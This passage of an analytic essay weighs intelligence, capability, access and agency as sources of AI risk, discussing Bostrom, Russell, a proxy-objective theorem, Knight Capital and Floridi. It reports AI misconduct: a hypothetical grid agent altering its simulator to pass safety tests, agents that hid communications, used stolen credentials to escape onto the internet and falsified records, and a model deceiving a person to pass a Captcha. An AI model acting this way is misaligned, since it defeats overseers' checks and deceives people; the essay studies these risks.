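Häggström shows that lacking a mind does not make a machine safe, but he does not show that a paperclip disaster is likely. His chess program forms new z-desires only to help it win, a goal that people chose for it, and it can act only on the board. A paperclip disaster would also require somebody to build a system that plans as well in the world at large as chess programs do at chess and pursues its goal without restraint.

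### Intelligence as the quality of decisions

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell avoid Searle's objection by defining intelligence without reference to consciousness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He chose this meaning because it is the most relevant to working out what a system would do.

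Bostrom uses an imaginary man from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how little his definition of intelligence includes. The man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man may still be superb at planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for prediction. By the same reasoning, a machine could be extremely intelligent and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He also allows for a powerful system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires.

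Pinker starts from nearly the same premise as Bostrom, that being smart is different from wanting something. Pinker infers that there is no reason to expect a clever machine to be hostile, while Bostrom infers that there is no reason to expect it to be friendly. The thesis alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also object that such arguments switch between this narrow meaning of "intelligence" and a fuller one.

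In *Superintelligence*, the book that Searle reviewed, Bostrom uses the same neutral definition. He describes it as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and says he makes no assumption about whether a machine's thoughts could really be about anything. MIRI points out that Searle's review mentions neither passage. MIRI also suggests imagining that you are trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. You would not much care whether it literally "plays chess", which Searle denied.

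MIRI's real-world example is the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 a fault in its software caused millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice, and it efficiently did something its programmers had not intended. This is good evidence that harm needs no bad motive, but weaker evidence that intelligence, even in Bostrom's thin sense, is dangerous, because the damage came from a fault in fast software with direct access to a market.

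Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gives a similar definition. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford quotes a 2014 statement in which he said his main concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A decision is high-quality if its expected outcome scores well on a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome and that a human designer has presumably written.

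Russell agrees with much of what the sceptics say about machines. As Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises his argument, machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI and thinks it is a mistake, because machines built this way are beneficial only if people write down their objectives completely and correctly. Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that an intelligent machine will serve whatever goals we set for it, but Russell thinks this is the source of the problem.

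### What happens to a variable that nobody scores

Russell's core argument is mathematical. Suppose a system controls several variables but its objective depends on only some of them. As the system maximizes its objective, it will often drive the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

Suppose a factory has 10 units of resources to divide between output, x, and a safety margin, s, so x + s = 10. The owner puts a program in charge and scores it on x alone, but the factory's real value to the owner is x multiplied by s, because neither output nor safety is worth anything without the other. A weak program tries a few plans and stops at x = 6, where the real value is 24, while a perfect one finds the highest score, x = 10, where the real value is 0.

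| Program | Output x | Safety margin s | Score | Real value (x × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Weak | 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

All three programs have the same control over the factory and the same objective, which does not penalize safety. The perfect program removes the margin only because the margin uses resources that could go into output, so the loss comes entirely from its greater ability. Up to a point, though, greater ability helps the owner. The very weak program would do better if it improved, and the best division is 5 and 5, which is worth 25. An owner who watched the program improve from x = 2 to x = 5 would therefore have good reason to trust it.

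The example depends on x and s competing for the same resources. If they did not, reducing the safety margin would not improve the program's result, which is why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". The owner can fix the objective by requiring a margin of at least 4. That works here because only one variable is missing and it is obvious which one, but Russell is worried about the variables that nobody remembers to include.

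### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove that the problem is general. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. A reward for curing cancer is an example. Such a reward is attractive because the designer does not need to know how to cure cancer, but for the same reason the designer cannot check every possible method beforehand. Training a system to copy what people do avoids this difficulty because it scores the actions themselves.

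In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer's real preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complicated to write down in full, so the designer gives an agent an approximate objective, called a proxy. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. The researchers then ask how good the result is by the designer's real preferences.

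They define catastrophe by comparing that result with two benchmarks:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy that somebody chooses without any information about the world or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result when a fully capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and probably nothing that people value would be left. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero.

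A result is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold, V†, which can be set from slightly above the primordial value up to the contemporary value. This definition is broader than the word suggests, because at the highest threshold any result worse than that of a useless machine counts as catastrophic.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests, leaving the grid at serious risk of a huge blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this because it would struggle to write a change that the engineers would accept. The designer could forbid both tricks after learning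 of them, but the next agent might find others.

By the theorem, a fully capable agent can stay above the safety threshold only if

I ≥ (1/p) × D

The symbols have the following meanings.

- I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the designer's real preferences.
- p concerns how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The highest of these probabilities is p.
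- D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the primordial value. Formally it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and another with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the real value in the primordial case. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer has to write the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If there are 1,000 groups of outcomes and only one will turn out to be possible, the agent will pick whatever the proxy ranks highest in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so to be reliably safe, they must put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group, which takes about 1,000 times as much information as doing it for one.

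If, for illustration, the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must then carry at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about someone's preferences, but it is not obviously unattainable. Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts for the coding agent, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits. Their larger amounts therefore require safe outcomes to be extremely rare, which they assume but do not prove.

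The theorem also has two strong conditions. The first is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad teaches the agent nothing about any other. Real preferences don't meet this condition, since a blackout on Tuesday is about as bad as a blackout on Monday. Another theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into clusters. A bound of the same form holds when the agent can generalise perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. The second condition is that what the designer values is unrelated to what is possible. This is doubtful for an electricity grid, because engineers have spent a century making the acceptable ways of running one easy to achieve.

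Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, and that a frozen system is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave it to later work to determine whether such a system behaves as if it were. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective once, at the start, so it does not cover an agent that keeps asking people what they want and updates its objective as they answer.

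A third result, called "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents that are less than fully capable. If a penalty keeps the agent close to the harmless policies that somebody could choose without information, even a proxy with very little information can do better than the contemporary value, provided that some of those policies are better than others. The factory behaves similarly, with its best result at x = 5 and its worst at x = 10. The law guarantees that a useful combination of proxy and penalty exists, but it does not provide a way to find it. Developers already constrain language models in a similar way, by keeping them close to their original versions during later training.

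### Consciousness and risk as separate questions

Russell asked readers to imagine analyzing a program and finding that running it would lead to the destruction of the human race. He argued that learning the program would also create consciousness should not change their prediction. VanRullen (2025) quotes this passage in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* and develops the point. He defines existential risk as the threat from a system that has both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity, and consciousness as subjective experience, or what it feels like to be something. He treats consciousness and intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, as two separate scales, and argues that existential risk rises with intelligence but, to a first approximation, does not depend on consciousness.

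VanRullen's main argument is a thought experiment in which a magic wand makes a present AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. The result, he writes, would be a conscious being with the intelligence of a cockroach, a mouse or possibly a parrot, and it is hard to see how that could lead to doomsday. This comparison already underrated AI systems in November 2025, and it fits badly with systems that now work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because the wand would also leave a far more capable system's plans and abilities unchanged. And if today's systems are already conscious, their consciousness has not led to doomsday so far.

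The wand example, however, works only if consciousness and intelligence can vary separately, which is part of what VanRullen wants to show. He recognises this and describes two ways they might be linked.

Consciousness might make AI safer. Empathy, in the sense of sharing another being's feelings, seems to require having feelings, so a conscious machine might be less inclined to hurt people. At least two companies give this as a reason for trying to build one. VanRullen claims only that consciousness could conceivably have this effect, and he points out that humans are conscious and still built nuclear weapons.

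In the other case, which he calls "conscious supremacy", some advanced abilities, perhaps including general reasoning, are impossible without consciousness. Companies racing to build more capable systems would then end up making conscious ones, on purpose or by accident, and consciousness and danger would increase together. This possibility should interest Searle's defenders more than it does VanRullen, because if advanced abilities require consciousness and no computer can be conscious, computers will never acquire those abilities, and their lack of a mind would make them safer. People can test this argument, unlike Searle's own, because it implies that progress should stop somewhere.

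VanRullen also considers what happens when people are wrong about consciousness. People who wrongly think a chatbot is conscious may harm themselves or others for its supposed benefit. Others may treat a conscious machine as a mere tool and make it suffer, which might lead an otherwise harmless machine to turn on people. Häggström likewise thinks consciousness matters a great deal for ethics. If advanced robots are conscious, it may be wrong to keep them as slaves, even though whether they are conscious has no effect on what they do to us.

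Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, denies machine consciousness as firmly as Searle did but is still alarmed about AI. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he calls AI systems "internally hollow" and writes that they have no feelings, innate preferences or underlying motivations. He also writes that controlling something more capable than all of humanity is already an immense challenge. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* raises a similar worry about how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than us.

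Suleyman gives the example of a 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be sealed off from one another. They were assigned only to score as high as possible on a benchmark. By his account, they built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break out onto the internet and look for information that would raise their score. They also falsified records of what they had done. Suleyman does not think any of them felt or wanted anything.

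Suleyman fears that such systems would be even harder to control if their developers trained them to believe that they might be conscious and have rights. On his account, a hollow machine cannot really believe anything, so this can only be what Häggström calls a z-belief, but Suleyman still expects it to change the machine's behaviour. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness, but his worry about control does not depend on such evidence.

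### Saying "capability" instead of "intelligence"

If a system is dangerous because of what it can do, "intelligence" may be a poor word for discussing the danger. Some researchers who worry about catastrophes prefer to talk about "capability" or "competence", and to keep "intelligence" for research into whether machines have real understanding.

People who hold this view have several reasons to prefer the word "capability" to "intelligence". Many people associate intelligence with being human, alive, conscious or emotional, and some have used the word to support ugly ideologies. Critics can also dismiss each new achievement as not true intelligence, which may be correct but has no bearing on whether a system can break into a company's network. "Intelligence" also suggests skill at mathematics more than skill at politics, although skill at manipulating people could be more dangerous. "Capability"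 raises the question "capable of what?", which people can answer with a test.

Replacing the word "intelligence" with "capability" can obscure the fact that an AI may acquire abilities nobody chose to build in. Someone who hears that AI may become highly capable of deception may reasonably reply that nobody should build in that capability, but this advice assumes that capabilities are separate parts. A chess program learns to set traps as it becomes good at chess, though nobody installs a trap-setting component. A language model that can predict how readers will react to a sentence can use that ability to explain something to them or to mislead them. Leading companies are also trying to build systems that are good at nearly everything, rather than selecting particular capabilities.

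Another objection is that "capability" covers too much. The strength of a robot arm is a capability, but nobody expects a stronger arm to be better at chemistry. Planning, deception and scientific research, however, all depend on modelling the world and predicting the effects of actions, so progress in one tends to bring progress in the others. The terms "intelligence" and "cognitive ability" at least suggest this common source, while "general capability" means only that the abilities occur together. The source matters to a developer who wants to remove one dangerous ability and keep the rest. If a system deceives people using the same predictions that make it a good tutor, its developer may not be able to remove the deception without making it a worse tutor.

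## The view that power and access matter more than intelligence

Some writers think the harm a system can do depends mainly on what people let it control, so a mediocre program connected to a bank may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that isn't connected to anything. They think Samuel and Searle, who asked whether a machine has a will of its own, and their critics, who asked what it can do, both put too much weight on the machine.

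### Mediocre AI with wide access

In March 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus warned of the danger from mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and connect to other software. He pointed to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program, even though they often produce made-up information.

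Marcus argued that power often matters more than intelligence, and that in practice power tends to mean access. His example was an idiot with the nuclear codes, who could end the world with very little intelligence and "a surplus of ill-deserved access".

The example isolates access well, but it leaves out how the idiot got the codes. If somebody simply handed them over, the remedy is to be more careful about who receives them. But if he talked a guard into giving him the codes, he had at least one ability that mattered, and a strict list of authorised people would not have stopped him. Another of Marcus's examples is of this second kind. OpenAI had observed a language model trick a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Marcus cited the case to show what criminals could do with such a model, but it also shows a system using its own ability to get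 past a barrier.

Most of Marcus's immediate fears concerned criminals and terrorists. The European police agency Europol had just warned that language models would make phishing and online fraud faster, more convincing and far more common. Marcus could imagine AI-assisted terrorism leading to a nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. He did not dismiss the worry about superintelligence, and called present models a dress rehearsal for systems that might be harder to control, but he argued that AI could do great damage before such systems existed.

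### Who turns capability into power

*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) describes the widely shared assumptions that more computing power leads to more intelligence and that the more intelligence one has, "the more one can impact one's environment". Anyone who accepts both assumptions has reason to worry about every larger model.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second assumption. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they think it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species. The word does not mean minor, since they class electricity and the internet as normal too. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they propose splitting the "slippery" concept of intelligence into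 capability and power. They think power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for judging AI's effects.

Human history gives this view some support. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had little more power over the world than chimpanzees did, and their later gains came more from tools and accumulated knowledge than from better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. An opponent can answer that chimpanzees never accumulated knowledge in this way, so human power did depend on a difference in ability, even if the effect took a long time to appear.

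In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, and people and organisations have to adopt it and change how they work. This can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene.

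On this view, safety depends mostly on measures outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", the principle of giving each program only the access its task requires. They put less trust in *alignment*, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. A model would often need a lot of information about the user to judge whether a request is harmful, and giving it that information would violate least privilege. They also do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them, or that the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor.

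They also favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes shocks more sudden when they do come.

The essay's boldest claim is that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But the essay sets aside military AI, which is a large exception. An army that fields an autonomous weapon has already given it the power to kill, so withholding that power is no longer an option.

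### What changed by November 2026

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and its effects. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, they ask how to make clinical trials faster, since AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years.

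They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. Their attitude to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, has changed more. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere near it. They barely discussed it because they thought the limits outside an AI system would remain however well it redesigned itself. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on the new organisation's research agenda. In the organisation's first tests, leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers they produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and expect capabilities to keep growing quickly.

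Kapoor and colleagues also seem less relaxed about how ready society is. Narayanan had written in his slides about preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 article calls for "dramatic institutional change" and describes resilience as the most neglected defence. This is compatible with the original essay, which also argued for resilience. But if outside limits could hold back a system of any capability, there would be less need for early warning of self-improvement. In practice, then, they treat capability as important, at least because institutions may have to adapt to it quickly.

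### Knight Capital

The best example of harm from access without intelligence is the trading accident that MIRI used against Searle. It happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the cause back to 2003.

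Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It once used a function called Power Peg, which had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. If anything had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept trading even after filling the customer's order.

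In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

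In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, slightly more than the $440 million MIRI reported.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading had begun, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

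Knight also lacked an automatic way to stop. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not halt trading. The firm's monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Power Peg did not need any intelligence to do this damage. It resembled a thermostat that can no longer read the temperature and so leaves the heating on. By Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of feedback, it had become less purposeful than its programmers intended, which is why it was dangerous. Its speed did matter, and speed is a capability, though not one people would call intelligence. A router that sent one order a second would have sent only 2,700 in that time. A comment from the technology publisher O'Reilly on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that they say too little about the risk of AI doing things at volumes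 and speeds that were never possible before.

A program intelligent enough to understand the 97 emails, or to notice that an average customer order had produced about 19,000 trades, might have raised the alarm. But intelligence did not guarantee a better response, since Knight's engineers had plenty of it and still made things worse. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have worked without any intelligence, and Power Peg had no means of looking for a way around it. The same limit would have stopped a much more intelligent router with a bad strategy, unless that router found a way around it.

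An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required a limit of this kind. Brokers with direct access to the markets had to control the risks of that access, however simple or clever their software. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this for AI, and Knight's case shows how such a rule can fail. Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It took steps to prevent that error but did not look for others.

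### Losing control when nobody gains it

Knight lost control of its trading, but no person or machine gained it. Most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that this leaves out much of what people care about. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, which are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. They argue that control in this sense has four requirements:

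- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, repeating this until it reaches the goal.
- They need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough strength, reach and speed to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

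Knight's control of its trading system failed at several points. Staff did not read the warnings, their monitoring tool lagged, and their attempt to fix the fault spread it. The system was also making 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to react to by hand.

Chin and colleagues conclude that individuals, groups and humanity can lose some control to AI "far below the level of superintelligence", and add that this has been possible for a long time. Their definition is useful because it directs attention to whatever people need to keep doing, such as growing food or trading shares. It is also very broad. A drought can take control away from a farmer too, and the definition puts Knight's trading failure, which lasted one morning, in the same category as a permanent takeover by machines.

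They deal with this partly by distinguishing levels of control, since people can lose control of a small matter without losing control of a large one. Knight's failure moved the prices of dozens of stocks, but the market survived. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and calls the case for expecting them to do so speculative. A simple program can therefore cause a loss of control that people recover from, but it is much less likely to cause an irreversible one unless somebody connects it to something like Marcus's nuclear codes.

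### How capability brings access

If people could decide a system's access separately from its capability, they could build very capable systems and still keep them harmless. The main objection to this view is that the two are hard to separate, because people give systems access because of what they can do. Knight's router had direct access to the exchanges because it was fast and useful, and it handled about one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Power Peg then had access that nobody had meant to give it.

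Competition adds to the pressure. A *Summary* of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI explains why people might deploy systems they have reason to fear. People will disagree about the danger, and the least cautious developer may go ahead first. Someone who stands to gain money or power may suffer only a fraction of the harm if things go wrong. Rivals may cut corners to get ahead. These reasons apply as much to widening a system's permissions as to releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this when they say that a firm that checks every action will lose to one that does not. Waymo made a similar choice when it gave its taxis more autonomy after the San Francisco power cut.

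A defender of the access view can say that firms will give important work only to systems that have proved reliable on smaller jobs. This will often be true, but Adept's investors paid to give wide access to models known to make things up. A good record can also mislead, as it would for the factory owner who scored a program on output alone.

Capable systems can also obtain access that nobody gave them. The Code Red worm got into web servers through a single flaw. The agents in the incident Suleyman described broke out onto the internet while working on a benchmark, which is evidence against the claim that risks arise only when people deploy AI.

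Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that many limits on AI's power are external to the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. This is convincing for some limits, such as the length of a clinical trial, which takes years partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Better software can do little to shorten that wait. Passwords, firewalls and permission lists are external too, but they consist of software, and AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in software. A human supervisor's approval is another external limit, and a persuasive system may be able to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, human fraudsters already talk their way past guards and bank clerks, so a system that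 equalled them could do the same at much greater scale.

Some writers agree that power is what matters but reach a more alarming conclusion. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument that superhuman systems might gradually gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources, which they could obtain more easily than people could. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escaped control, and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. Restricting the system's own access would not remove this danger, because a person could still make a weapon by following instructions from a model that only answers questions.

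*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor published the following year, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The denial seems right, because a slow start shows how fast organisations change but gives little evidence of how hard it would be to restrict a much more capable system.

Access still matters. Even the agents in Suleyman's incident needed a route to the internet, and every barrier slows a system down, which gives people a chance to notice what it is doing. But a barrier that stops a weak system may not stop a strong one, so a firm cannot judge its safety from its list of permissions alone.

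### What to expect as firms adopt agents

The dispute matters for firms that connect AI agents to their email, code and accounts. If access is the main source of danger, the risk should depend more on how much access a firm grants than on which model it uses. But if capability brings access, better models should cause trouble even in careful firms.

| | If access matters most | If capability brings access |
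|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Differ widely between firms that use the same model | Widen almost everywhere as models improve |
| Serious accidents | Happen mainly where controls are weak, often with mediocre models | Happen in well-run firms too, and more often with strong models |
| Human checks | Become a large part of people's work | Turn into a formality or disappear |
| Where trouble starts | In systems that firms have deployed | Sometimes in testing |

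Narayanan predicts in his slides that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. The consultant Mark Neely (2026) sees why firms might give up some of that control. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, he writes that capability now rarely holds organisations back, and that approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms do so instead. Some of these controls exist for good reasons and others out of habit. Neely wants managers to identify the habitual ones and redesign them, but accepts that organisations in a hurry break controls they later wish they had kept.

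According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This is a reasonable test of how fast AI spreads, but a less direct test of whether people can control it, because an assistant might work perfectly on the first day and never exceed its permissions.

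Accidents would be better evidence on control. Another failure like Knight's, in which a simple program did great damage because nobody had set an effective limit, would support the view that access matters most. The reply would gain support if an agent got around a limit that was working properly. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know what access the firm meant to give the agent and what access the agent used. Firms do not always keep clear records of this. Knight's unwanted shares built up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so on the morning of the accident its staff could not quickly work out where the shares were coming from.

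## The view that agency and intelligence are separate things

Some writers think people misunderstand AI because they assume that agency and intelligence go together. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI systems act successfully without any intelligence. Others want highly intelligent machines that never act by themselves. If either separation is possible, people building a threat model can treat agency as a separate component and consider what would happen without it.

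### Three criteria for an agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of agent that did not require free will, mental states or responsibility. They proposed three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

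A thermostat that learns its owners' habits meets all three criteria. It turns the heating on when the room cools (interactivity). Its internal clock switches it to a night setting at ten o'clock, whatever the temperature (autonomy). If the owners keep turning the heating up at six in the morning, it starts doing so itself (adaptability). An ordinary thermostat meets only the first criterion. Autonomy in this sense requires much less than operating without a person's direction.

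Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer considers. The owners see a thermostat whose rules have changed since last week. The engineer who wrote its software sees one fixed program that calculates a schedule from stored records, so at that level nothing has adapted. Wiener and Samuel also viewed the checkers program at different levels, with Wiener looking at its changing play and Samuel at the fixed rule for adjusting its weights.

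Floridi and Sanders define good and evil without reference to a mind. An observer sets a threshold on something measurable, and an agent is good if all its actions meet the threshold and evil if any action violates it. So a learning thermostat is evil if it is supposed to keep a hospital ward above 18 degrees and once lets it fall to 15. "Evil" is an odd word for a thermostat, but they treat responsibility as a separate matter, and their method resembles how an engineer sets a safety limit.

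*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the criteria leave out goal-directedness. A homing torpedo pursues its target but never changes its steering rules, so it does not count as an agent, though the learning thermostat does. Anyone who looked for danger only among such agents would miss the torpedo. The criteria may also be too broad. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three but are not agents.

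### Floridi's thesis

*AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) applied the idea to ChatGPT a few months after the chatbot's release. Floridi wrote that people had separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand, and so had "liberated agency from intelligence". A sea wave affects the world but cannot learn to do so more successfully, whereas ChatGPT improved because its developers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Floridi argues that people had previously attributed this kind of agency only to animals and to the gods and spirits they believed in.

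In a conversation between Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis (2025), Floridi compared AI with a dishwasher. A guest who finds clean dishes cannot tell whether a person or a machine washed them, and a reader likewise cannot tell from a good paragraph whether its source understood it. He also imagined a person and a machine assembling the same million-piece jigsaw from opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* emerge, while the machine has only white pieces to go on and matches them by shape over millions of steps.

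The jigsaw illustrates the thesis but does not support it, because Floridi assumes that the machine's pieces are blank. Someone who thinks language models understand a little would say that the models have learned some of the picture.

Floridi has kept to the thesis as AI has improved. He restated it in a 2025 Italian book, published in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence") in 2026. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he now speaks of "artificial agency", which he distinguishes from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of ordinary machines and the intentions of people. In *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture at Moritz College of Law, he suggests that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and instead ask what kind of agent it is.

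Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether AI has separated agency from intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Floridi uses the word to mean understanding, and in that sense he may well be right that AI has separated the two. But by Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only success across many environments, only narrow systems could have agency without intelligence.

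Floridi also explains how machines succeed without understanding. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes his idea of "enveloping," in which people rebuild the surroundings to suit the machine. No dishwasher could wash plates at a sink as a person does, so engineers built a closed box that cleans them with jets of water. This replaces a task that needs skill with one that needs only many simple steps. Floridi expects AI to do best where people can turn an activity into something like chess, whose rules settle every possible move, rather than football, whose rules only forbid certain things and leave the players to work out the rest.

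Enveloping is another reason access tends to spread. When a bank or hospital moves its work into software, it creates an environment in which a program can act, often long before anyone decides to let one. A language-model agent can then use software designed for people. It needs less new enveloping than a dishwasher did, because offices have already done most of it.

### Why Floridi fears companies more than superintelligence

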